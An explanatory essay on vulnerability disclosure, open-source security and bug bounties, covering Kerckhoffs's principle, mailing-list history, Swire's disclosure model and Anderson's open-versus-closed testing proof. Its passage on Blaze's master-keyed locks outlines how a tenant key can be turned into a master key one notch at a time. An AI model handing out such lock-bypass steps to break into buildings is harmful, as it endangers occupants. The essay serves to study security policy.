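# Open disclosure, open-source software and bug bounties: when does openness strengthen security?

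## What do open source, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties make public?

Open-source software, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties are three ways of letting outsiders examine computer systems. Open-source software has source code, the text that programmers write, that anyone may read, change and share. Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid vulnerabilities under set rules. Many people in computer security have long held that defenders gain more than attackers when outsiders can look. Others have always disagreed, and the dispute has recently spread to AI research, AI models that find vulnerabilities, and flaws in the models themselves.

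### The life of a flaw

In an invented example, a programmer adds a function to Lantern, an open-source program that thousands of websites use to resize the pictures their visitors upload. Each picture file begins with a number that gives its size. The function sets aside that much memory and then copies in the picture without checking that it fits. If the number is too small, the picture spills over into neighbouring memory, where a skilled attacker can place instructions and have the web server run them. The code is public for four years, but few people read it and nobody, including the programmer, notices the mistake.

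Then Ines, a security researcher, finds the flaw. She supposes she is the only person who knows about it, but she cannot rule out rediscovery (also called bug collision), in which a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. The other party may even have found it first. At this stage the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch yet. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability.

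Ines privately reports a vulnerability to the maintainer of Lantern, the person who reviews changes to the open-source project and releases its new versions. She attaches a picture file that crashes a test server. Her report starts an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the vulnerability keeps it private while the maintainer prepares a fix. The maintainer brings in two colleagues and warns the companies that bundle Lantern with their own products. Perhaps a dozen people now know about the vulnerability, and an attacker could learn of it by breaking into any of their mailboxes.

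The maintainer releases the two-line patch in a new version, with a public notice that lets anyone learn about a flaw previously known to a dozen people. Ines releases her file as a proof of concept, which is published code showing that a vulnerability can be exploited. Within days, a stranger turns it into an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's publication and its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first.

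Meanwhile, website owners install the new version at different times. A large retailer does so that evening, a school waits for the summer holidays, and some sites never update. The flaw is now an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that attackers can still exploit on any site without the patch.

Bruce Schneier (2001), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, imagined a graph of the danger from such a flaw over time and called the area under the curve the "Window of Exposure". The curve climbs as more people learn of the flaw. It jumps by orders of magnitude once someone writes an attack tool, because the tool is free to copy and people with no skill can run it. It drops when the patch comes out, but never to zero, because so many computers go unpatched. Schneier did not fit the curve to data, but it helps show what the two camps disagree about. Supporters of secrecy try to keep the curve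 low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while supporters of publication try to shorten it by hurrying the fix. Which approach leaves the smaller area is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one flaw to the next.

### Code, flaws and permission

Lantern's code was open from the start, but its flaw became public only with the release. Ines didn't need permission to test the program because she ran it on her own computer. If she had tried her file on somebody's live website without the owner's consent, she would have risked prosecution.

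A project can publish its source code without disclosing its vulnerabilities. Schneier reported that in the autumn of 2001 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system, put out a release without the usual details about security. They feared the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that restricts the publication of ways around copy protection. Anyone could still read the code, but the developers did not explain what had been wrong with it.

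Microsoft kept the source code of Windows NT, its operating system for businesses, private, but outsiders publicly posted many of its flaws without being invited to. By 1997 there were so many that a consultant, Russ Cooper, started a separate mailing list for them, according to *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers turned professionals.

A company can also permit outsiders to test its systems without disclosing much about them. A bank, for example, may invite anyone to attack its payment service and pay them for the flaws they find, but keep its code closed and require them to keep their findings secret. This kind of bounty makes public the bank's rules and rewards, and very little else.

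Without permission, someone who finds a flaw may keep quiet about it even if he would like to publish it. The researcher Niels Ferguson found a weakness in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but withheld it because he feared prosecution under copyright law. Intel dismissed the weakness as "theoretical". Schneier pointed out that a prospective buyer had no real information and could only choose whom to trust.

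### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case for open design is older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for years. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applied to the tables, code dictionaries and machines, while the key, which the correspondents choose and can change, stays secret. In the modern wording given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the security of a cipher system "must lie in the choice of its keys only", and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

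Kerckhoffs had a practical worry that if too many people hold a system that depends on secrecy, any battle one of them fights may give it away, even without a traitor. He condemned the code dictionary that the French army was then using for this reason alone. An army can change a lost key far more easily than it can replace a dictionary that hundreds of officers carry. Petitcolas argues more generally that every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Claude Shannon, who later gave the study of ciphers a theoretical basis, worked from the assumption that "the enemy knows the system".

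Kerckhoffs expected the objection that nobody could build an unbreakable cipher under these conditions. He agreed that such a cipher could not be mathematically unbreakable, but maintained that it could still be unbreakable in practice.

The opposite policy is security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. For example, a company might keep its staff records at an unlisted web address with no password. The records are protected only until somebody guesses or leaks the address.

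Strictly read, Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about what a designer should assume. An army can design a cipher as if the enemy already had a copy and still keep the manual secret. The principle also does not settle what to do about a known flaw, because a system already fails its test if anyone who learns of the flaw gains an advantage. Anyone who cites Kerckhoffs in favour of publishing vulnerabilities therefore needs a separate argument, and people mainly argue that publication puts pressure on vendors and warns users.

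Kerckhoffs favoured making both encryption methods and their weaknesses public. He wanted the army to accept only methods that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy. In the same article, he promised a new way of breaking the most common ciphers with changing alphabets, and he did not think himself a bad citizen for exposing weaknesses that foreign enemies might use.

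### Who learns of a flaw, and when

*Disclosure Choices*, a guide from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, says that people who handle a flaw repeatedly ask, "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The three main positions on disclosure are different answers to this question. "Vendor" here means whoever supplies the product.

| Position | Who learns of the flaw | What they learn | When |
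|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | The finder, and at most a few others such as the vendor | Anything up to the full details, often under a confidentiality agreement | The public never learns of it |
| Coordinated disclosure | The vendor or maintainer first, sometimes through a coordinator; then everyone | A full private report, then a public notice that may leave out the proof of concept | The public learns after a fix or a deadline |
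| Full disclosure | Everyone | All the details, typically with a proof of concept | At once; the vendor may get no warning |

CERT/CC also describes two intermediate forms. In private disclosure, the vendor tells only its own customers. This works if the vendor can reach all of them, but it is seldom practical for open-source software because nobody has a list of all the users. In limited disclosure, the public learns enough to protect itself, but the finder or vendor withholds the technical details to slow down anyone writing an exploit. Some open-source projects instead discuss flaws in their own software publicly, so that more people can review them and test the proposed fixes.

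The results of non-disclosure are hard to judge because, as CERT/CC notes, a flaw that nobody reveals leaves no record for researchers to count. Evidence about disclosure therefore comes almost entirely from publicly disclosed flaws.

### From Zardoz to deadlines

Neil Gorsuch made an early attempt at a middle way between secrecy and full disclosure with a mailing list for administrators of Unix, an operating system common in universities and large companies. He ran it from 1989 to 1991, and people called it Zardoz after the computer that hosted it. Gorsuch (1989), in *Security mailing list*, explained that it existed to warn administrators of serious dangers "BEFORE they become common knowledge". He wrote that he did not believe in security through obscurity but would not spread break-in methods to the whole world either, and he considered the list an "excellent compromise".

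So he vetted the members. Applicants had to write from the address of a site's registered contact or from the master account of a registered machine. A master account on a workstation did not qualify, because workstations were so easy to break into.

A restricted list of unfixed flaws is also a valuable target for attackers. Hackers sought the Zardoz archives throughout the list's life, and it was an open secret that its postings circulated among them. In 2011 an intruder planted a backdoor, a hidden means of entry, on the server of Vendor-Sec, a private list where distributors of open-source systems discussed vulnerabilities. He could read all its traffic, and the list had to close, according to eWeek's *Linux Security Mailing List Infiltrated, Crippled by Hackers* (2011). Someone signing himself Zardoz then jokingly asked to have his backdoor moved to the replacement list. Alexander (2011),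 writing on an open-source security list, took the reminder seriously: "It's the same tradeoff". These episodes show that an embargo depends on the security of the people inside it, but they do not prove that private lists do more harm than good, since nobody counted the attacks that early warning prevented.

The other channel was CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon, which began work in 1988 and whose coordination centre is today's CERT/CC. People reported flaws to CERT, which checked them, alerted the vendors, and published them only once a fix was available. According to Schneier, many flaws stayed open for years because a vendor that never produced a fix never faced publication. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak up.

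In October 2001 a Finnish research group found flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, and chose not to publish them because the problem was so large. CERT, which had been accused of sitting on reports, said that the process took so long because there were so many vendors to contact. Crypto-Gram added in March 2002 that some vendors did not take the problem seriously. Part of the delay came from the number of vendors that shared the flaws, which a stricter publication rule would not have reduced.

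Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public and initially unmoderated mailing list, in November 1993 for people who had lost patience with how security flaws were being handled. A 1995 version of its welcome message promised new subscribers full details of Unix flaws, including how to exploit and repair them (Bugtraq, 1995). The earliest archived post discussed a recent CERT advisory. According to Goerzen and Coleman, a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the post's writer for giving exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". Not all subscribers wanted CERT gone. Steve Simmons (1994) agreed on the list that having CERT was better than not having it, and added that it did a different job from Bugtraq's.

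Not all of them wanted everything published at once. Pete Hartman (1994), in *disclosure list announcement*, polled his fellow readers and got 25 usable replies. Two opposed full disclosure, and seven wanted it "timed/staged". That is a tiny sample of volunteers, but it shows that the idea of publishing on a schedule was already circulating among the most committed advocates of openness.

By 2001 the two sides disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, had just attacked the publication of vulnerabilities as "information anarchy", and Microsoft was proposing a 30-day period of secrecy. CERT was by then giving vendors 45 days, although paying subscribers learned of vulnerabilities immediately. Schneier defended full disclosure against Culp, but he also wanted researchers to warn the vendor a few weeks ahead and then publish as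 promised. His approach would now be called coordinated disclosure with a deadline, but older texts often include it under "full disclosure".

*Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes the settlement reached in the 2000s, when hackers took jobs in the industry and worked out disclosure policies with vendors. Under these policies, a finder publishes a flaw once it is fixed, or earlier if the vendor neglects its duty. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, later made a 90-day deadline familiar.

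The name "coordinated disclosure" took longer to settle. Many people said "responsible disclosure", which led vendors to call finders irresponsible for publishing without a patch, and finders to call vendors irresponsible for being slow to write one. CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" for that reason. Microsoft adopted the term in 2010, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA has since done the same, according to TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure*.

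Some people never accepted the bargain. In July 2002, a group that thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse launched an unmoderated rival list called Full-Disclosure. Posts to Bugtraq stopped in early 2021. It reopened in August 2026 under a new owner, Jonathan Brossard. Jeff Moss, the founder of the hacker conference DEF CON, welcomed its return and again raised the choice between full and coordinated disclosure.

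Goerzen and Coleman trace early experiments with bug bounties in part to the full disclosure movement, which pushed companies to try to find flaws before they became public. Many companies still did not pay for reports, however. In 2009, the researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced the "No More Free Bugs" campaign at the CanSecWest security conference, arguing that companies were profiting from flaws that outsiders found and reported for free.

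## Why would revealing a weakness make a system safer?

Anyone who publishes a flaw also tells attackers about it. The argument that defenders usually gain more has five premises, and any of them can be false in a particular case. Ines's flaw in Lantern, the invented picture program, illustrates why each premise matters.

### Five premises

This argument depends on attackers already knowing about the flaw or being about to find it. If a gang is already breaking into websites through Lantern, it learns nothing from Ines's notice. But if nobody else would have found the flaw for ten years, her notice shows every attacker who reads it a way in. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who later studied the publication of AI research, call knowledge that someone would have got even without publication "counterfactual possession". Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, gave a good example for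 his opponents' side. SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), had just spread across the internet, and its author might never have written it without the public details of the flaw it used.

Defenders must also learn something they can use from the publication. A website owner who reads about Lantern can switch off picture uploads. If that is impossible, he can at least watch the vulnerable function more closely, as a subscriber to the Full Disclosure list pointed out. Rich (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, a post on the security blog Securosis, replied that most users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves and must wait for the vendor. An early warning does little to help those users.

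It therefore matters whether a fix exists or someone can make one. Lantern needed only two new lines. If nobody can change the flawed design, publishing the flaw mostly informs people of a danger they still face.

The fix then has to reach everyone. A patch takes almost no effort to copy, so Ines's one discovery can protect thousands of websites whose owners have never heard of her. But the school that waits for the summer holidays to install it stays unprotected until then, while more attackers know how to break in.

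The last premise is that publicity makes vendors act. A company that ignores a private report may move quickly once its customers start complaining. If the company would have fixed the flaw anyway, early publication only adds danger. If it has gone out of business, publicity won't produce a patch.

The premises can partly make up for one another. Even a modest benefit to defenders justifies publishing a flaw that attackers are already using. If attackers would never have found the flaw, the case for publishing it depends almost entirely on how quickly the fix spreads.

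### Swire's four cases

Programmers told Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University and formerly the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, that there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". His article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) uses two variables to explain how both could be right. The first is how much disclosure helps attackers by alerting them to something they would otherwise have missed. The second is how much it helps defenders by showing them how to fix a vulnerability or by alerting more of them to it. Each variable can be low or high, which gives four cases.

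| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: a street map | Open source: the design of an encryption method |
| Much help to attackers | Military: the position of booby traps around a base | Information sharing: what the FBI knows about a suspect, passed to the CIA |

Disclosure improves security in the open-source case and damages it in the military case. In the public domain it hardly matters, because burglars and police can both buy the same map. Information sharing is harder to judge. Swire's abstract, which Farber (2004) forwarded to his mailing list in *Interesting article on security and disclosure*, uses the FBI and the CIA as its example. If the FBI tells the CIA about a suspect, more officers can look for him, but more people could also alert him. It may be best to tell only a few trusted people, as in an embargo.

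Swire attributes the difference between armies and software users partly to organisation. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to strengthen a defence, so it gains little by telling the public. Lantern's maintainer has no list of users and no authority over them, and can reach them only through a public notice that attackers will also read.

### A pit works best the first time

Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. In an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he imagined a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. A trespasser may well fall in the first time. If he survives, he can tell his friends where the pit is, or post its location on the internet, and then everyone walks round it. The owner can dig more pits to make something like a minefield. He can also move them between attacks, so that the trespassers'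 map is out of date and every visit is again a first attack.

A soldier who walks into a minefield risks his life to learn the position of one mine. A firewall, which controls what traffic may enter a network, is much easier and safer to test. An attacker can send it thousands of messages from another country, note which ones get through, and try again the next day. A mass-market program is even easier to test. The attacker can buy one copy, crash it at home as often as he likes, and use what he learns against every other customer, because they all run the same code. Swire later named three features that often distinguish computer defences from physical ones: attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt, and share what they learn. He added that some physical defences have the same features.

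However, it is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns. Adam Shostack, a security specialist who admired the article, warned about this in *Swire on Disclosure*. A defender who expects attackers to take weeks to work out a secret may leave a system open when those attackers need only an afternoon. Swire agreed that the estimate was often difficult.

### When secrecy still helps

According to Swire, advocates of open source assume that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads effective defences to other people. He thought secrecy was useful more often than they admitted, because at least one of these assumptions often fails in practice.

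Private keys, passwords and safe combinations are the clearest exceptions to the claim that attackers gain little from disclosure. Publishing a password lets attackers in and teaches other defenders nothing. Kerckhoffs had already made this exception for keys, so few people on either side of the debate would dispute it.

Secret surveillance is a more interesting exception because it can stay secret through repeated attacks. A burglar who sees his partner fall into a pit knows where the pit is, but he may never learn about a hidden camera, however often he walks past it, if the owner does not publish the pictures. Swire therefore doubted that security alone could justify opening the code of Carnivore, the FBI's system for monitoring e-mail. He accepted that there might be other reasons to open it, and secrecy about surveillance does make abuse harder to detect.

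Whether disclosure improves a design depends on who is available to work on it. Swire compared programmers inside and outside the organisation by their expertise, their incentives to improve the defence, and whether their expertise would last. Publishing the code of an obscure payroll system may attract no competent volunteers. Publication can also spread defences to other people, but an organisation that can contact all its users privately has less need of it.

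Swire also compared the open-source view with the efficient capital markets hypothesis, which in its strong form holds that share prices already reflect all public and private information. An advocate of openness who says that disclosure never helps attackers similarly assumes that attackers already know every flaw. Swire doubted this because programmers had told him that finding a new vulnerability took expertise and a lot of hard work. Shostack answered that attackers need to know only enough to break in. Swire conceded that, if this was right, there was less reason for secrecy. They were arguing about how good the underground trade in flaws was, which Shostack admitted was hard to know. Later studies of rediscovery have tried to quantify part of the question.

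### Objections from the Full Disclosure list

In August 2004, Swire sent his draft to the Full Disclosure mailing list and asked for comments. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, called it "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit. He particularly disliked the comparisons with physical security. He wrote that the owner of a chair will notice if somebody steals it, but may have no idea that somebody hacked his computer today.

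Aitel also objected to an example in which a hacker has only one copy of a program and is afraid to experiment because the program may freeze. A researcher can run a program as many times as he wants, so one copy is enough. Swire replied that this was his point about repeated attacks, and that some programs run only on other people's computers. Aitel rejected this reply. He said Swire was using "attack" to mean both studying a program and breaking into a live machine, and that researchers usually study a program on equipment they control completely. If it freezes or rewrites itself, they restore its earlier state. He acknowledged that web applications were one of the few exceptions.

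Aitel was right about the example, but his correction strengthens Swire's general claim. An attacker who practises on his own copy of a widely sold program can fail a thousand times without alerting anyone, so a secret inside that program is even less safe than Swire had supposed. The claim applies less well to a break-in at a particular company, where the attacker may have only one chance and may not know where the alarms are. That company can run open-source software and still benefit from keeping its alarms secret. An online service whose code never leaves the owner's computers also gives attackers no copy to practise on, so they have to experiment where the owner might see them.

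Aitel's more serious objection was that Swire had not tested his claim or defined what made secrecy "effective". Swire rates his variables only as "high" or "low", and people who disagree about a flaw can classify it differently. They can use the model to identify what they need to find out, but not to decide whether to publish.

Barry Fitzgerald, another subscriber, objected that Swire had exaggerated the conflict between open source and the military. Free-software licences give rights to people who receive a program. A programmer who never distributes a program has no duty to show it to anyone, so an advocate of open source can accept that the plans for a Trident missile should stay secret. Fitzgerald added that armed forces use a great deal of public technology and benefit from disclosure too.

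Swire called this critique "really thoughtful". It corrects his account of what open-source advocates believe, but a licence determines only who is entitled to see the code. Swire's question of whether people are safer when outsiders see it remains open for every program that people distribute.

### What vendors gain from secrecy

The 2004 model is about what would be best for everyone, but the person who decides whether to disclose may want something else. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, therefore distinguished the security motive, which is to protect the system and the people who depend on it, from the competitive motive, which is to help the owner beat its rivals. A company may hide a safe design because it is a trade secret, or publish a design because it wants everyone to adopt it as a standard.

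Swire examined both motives for open-source software, proprietary software and government systems. He found that open-source and proprietary developers behaved more alike than most commentators believed. His summary for the Full Disclosure list (2005) noted that open-source security experts used "stealth firewalls" and that open-source programmers used gaps in their licences to keep valuable information to themselves. Makers of proprietary software often disclosed a good deal because large customers demanded it. Swire had argued in 2001 that government agencies had strong incentives to keep too much secret because they do not have to win customers.

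Private motives can also lead to too little disclosure when other people bear the harm. If a company loses its customers' personal data, the customers suffer much of the damage. According to the Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire favoured laws requiring companies to disclose such breaches, by writing to the people affected in serious cases and reporting to a government agency in lesser ones. He also wanted the laws to expire after a time so that legislators would have to review them.

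In his best-known defence of full disclosure, a January 2007 essay, Schneier called it "a damned good idea". He said that the case for secrecy wrongly assumes that hackers cannot find flaws themselves and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody knows about. A flaw hurts users much more than the company that sold them the program, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. Schneier concluded that users should make that problem worse for the company.

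He said that for years companies ignored private reports, or dismissed flaws as "theoretical" when no details had been published, and that they began to fix flaws only when researchers published everything. He still favoured giving vendors time to fix flaws before publication, but he thought they used that time only because they feared publication. Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) had similarly argued, against one of his earlier posts, that the threat of publication made vendors act.

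Schneier lived through these events, and his account of the incentives is convincing, but it is one participant's recollection and doesn't count how many vendors changed their behaviour or how many users were attacked in the meantime. Marcus Ranum published an opposing view at the same time. According to an announcement on Bugtraq, he thought disclosure was a marketing ploy that had produced a "grey-market economy in exploits". Another Securosis post, *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, urged supporters of full disclosure to admit that they were helping unskilled attackers, but also said that without it many vendors would hide their flaws and avoid the expense of patching.

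Schneier also argued that people who know about a flaw can judge their own risk and decide what to buy. This argument does not depend on vendors, and it matters most when nobody can supply a cheap fix.

### Blaze's master keys

Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, found such a flaw in door locks. Many offices, schools and apartment blocks use master-keyed locks, in which each door opens with its own key and with a master key that opens every door. Blaze showed in *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002) that a person with the key to one door can make the master key with a metal file and a few blank keys.

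The method works because the lock lets an attacker test one notch at a time. If a key has six notches, each with eight possible depths, there are 8⁶, or 262,144, possible keys. But at each position the lock accepts either the tenant key's depth or the master key's. The attacker copies the tenant's key, varies a single notch, and sees whether the door still opens. With seven other depths to try at each of six positions, he needs at most 42 tests. Blaze estimated that the attack typically takes fewer than fifty, which the attacker could spread over several visits. Because the attacker can test the lock repeatedly, it is much closer to Swire's example of a firewall than to his example of a minefield.

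In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), Blaze explained that he had been quietly sending the details to locksmiths, law enforcement and security specialists since the previous autumn. He went public in January after seeing some evidence that the details were circulating in the underground. *The New York Times* then put the story on the front page of its business section.

Some attackers certainly knew the techniques already. Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote that they were over 100 years old and that any locksmith who had taken the trade association's course knew them. Schneier mentioned a thief who in 1994 made his own master key to a series of safe-deposit boxes and stole $1.5 million in jewels. But nobody knows how many other thieves could have done the same, and some presumably first learned of the method from the newspaper.

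Most customers had not heard about the weakness. Blaze (2003) complained in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that locksmiths had known about it for more than half a century without warning them. Angry locksmiths wrote to him that everybody knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Better lock designs existed, but few people bought them because few knew why they should.

The argument for disclosure assumes that the weakness can be fixed, and Blaze admitted that this one had no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. A building's owner could limit the damage by dividing the doors among several master keys, or buy locks whose key blanks were supposed to be hard to obtain, although attackers could often get or make those too. Even if a locksmith published a better design, someone would have to replace the lock on every door, whereas one programmer can patch Lantern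 for thousands of websites.

The programmer Bram Cohen (2003) asked whether Blaze had compared the cost of better locks or looked at how people usually break in. These questions were reasonable, because if most burglars use a crowbar, an expensive new lock may protect almost nobody. On the same mailing list, Len Sassaman (2003) reported the prevailing opinion in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. Schneier thought users should have the chance to judge. He argued that many customers might have decided to do without master keys even if no better lock had existed.

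In a later online discussion, Blaze recalled the locksmiths' argument that fixing the flaw would be so expensive that everyone was better off if it stayed secret. He rejected the argument, but conceded that secrecy "kind of worked, for about a hundred years". Another participant doubted even that, because a man with a locksmith friend could have used the method to terrorise a former girlfriend without anybody hearing about it. Without a count of such break-ins before and after 2003, we cannot tell whether publication reduced them. Blaze does not regret publishing, and when he finds that a friend has a master-keyed lock, he makes the friend change it to one that opens with a single key.

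## Does openness help attackers and defenders equally in theory?

Swire's model rates the help that disclosure gives to each side only as "high" or "low". Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, had tried to calculate the effect two years before Swire published his model. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), he proved that, under the usual assumptions about software testing, opening a system helps attackers and defenders by exactly the same factor. He used "open" to describe any system in which flaws are easier to find. Published source code is the obvious example, but a legal ban on reporting defects can close a system much as a secret design does.

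Some people thought Anderson was claiming that open systems are never better than closed ones. He denied this in a fuller version of the proof, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, and compared his result to a theorem about auctions. Under ideal conditions, any well-designed auction earns the seller the same amount on average. But when European governments auctioned radio frequencies to phone companies, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. The theorem is still useful because economists can use it to work out which conditions to check, and Anderson wanted his own theorem used in the same way.

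### Why large programs improve slowly

The proof depends on a model of testing from *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999). In the model, testers try random inputs for t hours and repair every flaw they hit. Each flaw has a rate E, the chance per hour that a test will trigger it, and its chance of surviving t hours of testing is e^(−Et). A flaw with a rate of 1/1,000 takes 1,000 hours to find on average, and has less than one chance in 20,000 of remaining after 10,000 hours.

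Large programs improve much more slowly than that. Adams, who studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, found that the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to testing time, so doubling the testing halves the rate. An engineer who wants a program to run for 10,000 hours between failures must test it for at least that long.

Brady and colleagues explained the difference by adding up all the flaws. Each contributes its rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there, or E × e^(−Et). After 10,000 hours, the 1,000-hour flaw contributes almost nothing because the testers have almost certainly removed it. A 100,000-hour flaw is probably still present, but it causes only about one failure in 110,000 hours. A 10,000-hour flaw contributes the most, about one failure in 27,000 hours. At any moment, then, most failures come from flaws that take about as long to find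 as the testing has lasted. If a program has flaws of many different difficulties, with similar numbers in each tenfold range, the total failure rate is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. (Anderson's own papers omit the factor E from the printed sum, but the result needs it.)

### How the factors cancel

Suppose K is 1 and testers have worked with the source code for t = 10,000 hours. An attacker who also has the source code will then find flaws at a rate of K/t, or one per 10,000 hours.

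Now suppose the company keeps the code secret and flaws are λ times harder to find without it, where λ is 4. If its testers had the code but attackers do not, the attackers' rate falls to K/(λt), or 1/40,000, so secrecy makes the program four times safer.

If the testers also had to work without the code, their 10,000 hours accomplished only as much as 2,500 hours with it. An attacker with the code would then succeed at a rate of 1/2,500. The actual attackers are four times slower because they don't have the code, so their rate is 1/(4 × 2,500), or 1/10,000, the same as for the open program.

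| Attackers' hourly chance of finding a flaw | Attackers have the source | Attackers lack the source |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had the source | 1/10,000 | 1/40,000 |
| Testers lacked the source | 1/2,500 | 1/10,000 |

Anderson argued that commercial software usually belongs in the bottom right cell rather than the top right, even though a company's own testers can read its code. Dozens of employees may test a large product for months, but tens of thousands of outside volunteers, called beta testers, then try it without the code. Even if λ were 100, 50,000 volunteers would accomplish as much as 500 employees. This argument is weaker for specialised products with few outside testers. It is also weaker if the volunteers report only crashes that annoy them, because an attacker tries inputs that no ordinary user would.

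### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that programmers fix them immediately. It also assumes that secrecy slows testers and attackers by the same factor.

The early harm and later benefit of openness balance only when a program has many flaws that vary in how hard they are to find, so the theorem may not apply to a small program with three or four. Suppose a program has a single flaw, which takes on average 1,000 hours of testing to find with the source code and 4,000 without it. At first, the open version is four times as dangerous. But its testers are more likely to remove the flaw early, and after about 1,850 hours the closed version is more dangerous. By 10,000 hours it is about 450 times as dangerous.

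The evidence for K/t is also mixed. It fits Adams's IBM data well, and Anderson thought Eric Rescorla's figures on how slowly vulnerabilities run out were consistent with it. But *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, 2010) reports that when Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted several models to vulnerability data from real systems, Anderson's fitted worst.

### Why real systems differ

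Anderson expected real systems to depart from these assumptions, and most of his second paper discusses how they do. Repairs, for example, are rarely immediate. According to Adams, IBM fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time somebody reported it. Companies release fixes in batches because testing and shipping each one costs money, and customers delay installing them because a bad update can stop a critical system. In *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics*, Challet and Le Du simulated debugging and found that releasing each fix immediately speeds it up, which favours open-source projects that work this way.

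K/t also describes only the long run, and the short-term effects Anderson called transients may matter more to the people under attack. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source code for places where it might work, but an attacker may have to build special tests to try it on Windows. Opening old code also creates a transient. In the example above, if the company publishes the code after 10,000 hours of closed testing, the attackers' rate immediately rises from 1/10,000 to 1/2,500. Testers then need another 7,500 hours with the code to bring it back to 1/10,000. If the company had kept the code closed, the rate would by then have been 1/17,500.

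*Increased security through open source* (2008) accepts that opening the code increases a system's exposure, but argues that doing so improves security in the long run. In Anderson's basic model, the open program only becomes as secure as the closed one. It can become more secure only if openness changes something else, such as how well people write the code.

Anderson thought open programs might have a lower K. Programmers may be more careful if they expect others to read their work, and open projects attract many talented graduate students, while commercial deadlines make even good programmers careless. Companies also tend to add as many features as they can, and the new code introduces new flaws.

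The quality of testing also varies. Hostile testers find more security flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. In the early 1990s, Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who had no legal way to watch it, worked hard to break the encryption. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so with equal code and equally effective testers it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, and Anderson inferred that better code or better testing made up for Linux's smaller number of users. That inference is a guess from a crude count, since the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look as well as how many flaws there are.

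Flaws are also sometimes correlated. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. Correlation can also help defenders, because a single improvement to programming tools can protect many programs that have the same kind of memory flaw as Lantern.

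Some of Anderson's reasons concern the vendor's costs and incentives. Beta testers with source code would report more flaws early, and the company's staff would have to fix many more of them to reach the same reliability. Avoiding this transaction cost can be a sensible reason to keep the source closed. Other motives are worse for users. Companies ship early to capture a market, and managers who have promised their bosses a secure product don't want to admit to flaws. Anderson and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

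He thought that very rare flaws favour attackers whether a system is open or closed. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker can use any of them, so he will find one he can use after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but there is only a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's flaw is among them.

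### A race for each flaw

Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, at the Technical University of Dresden, built their model around this race. They objected that the attackers and defenders in Anderson's model only watch a program fail at random, which makes it hard to model differences between the two groups. They imagined the same program in two universes, open in one and closed in the other, and asked who would find a given flaw first.

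Each day, every attacker and every defender examines one randomly chosen part of the program. Let p̂ be the chance that at least one attacker finds the flaw that day, and q̂ the chance that at least one defender does. The side that finds the flaw first wins, and the attackers win if both sides find it on the same day. Härtig and colleagues justified the rule for ties by pointing out that a crude exploit can do harm immediately, whereas defenders have to test a patch, distribute it and rely on users to install it.

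On any given day, the defenders win with probability q̂(1 − p̂), because they must find the flaw and the attackers must miss it. The attackers win with probability p̂. If nobody finds it, the same race starts again the next day. The defenders' overall chance of winning is therefore:

q̂(1 − p̂) / (q̂(1 − p̂) + p̂)

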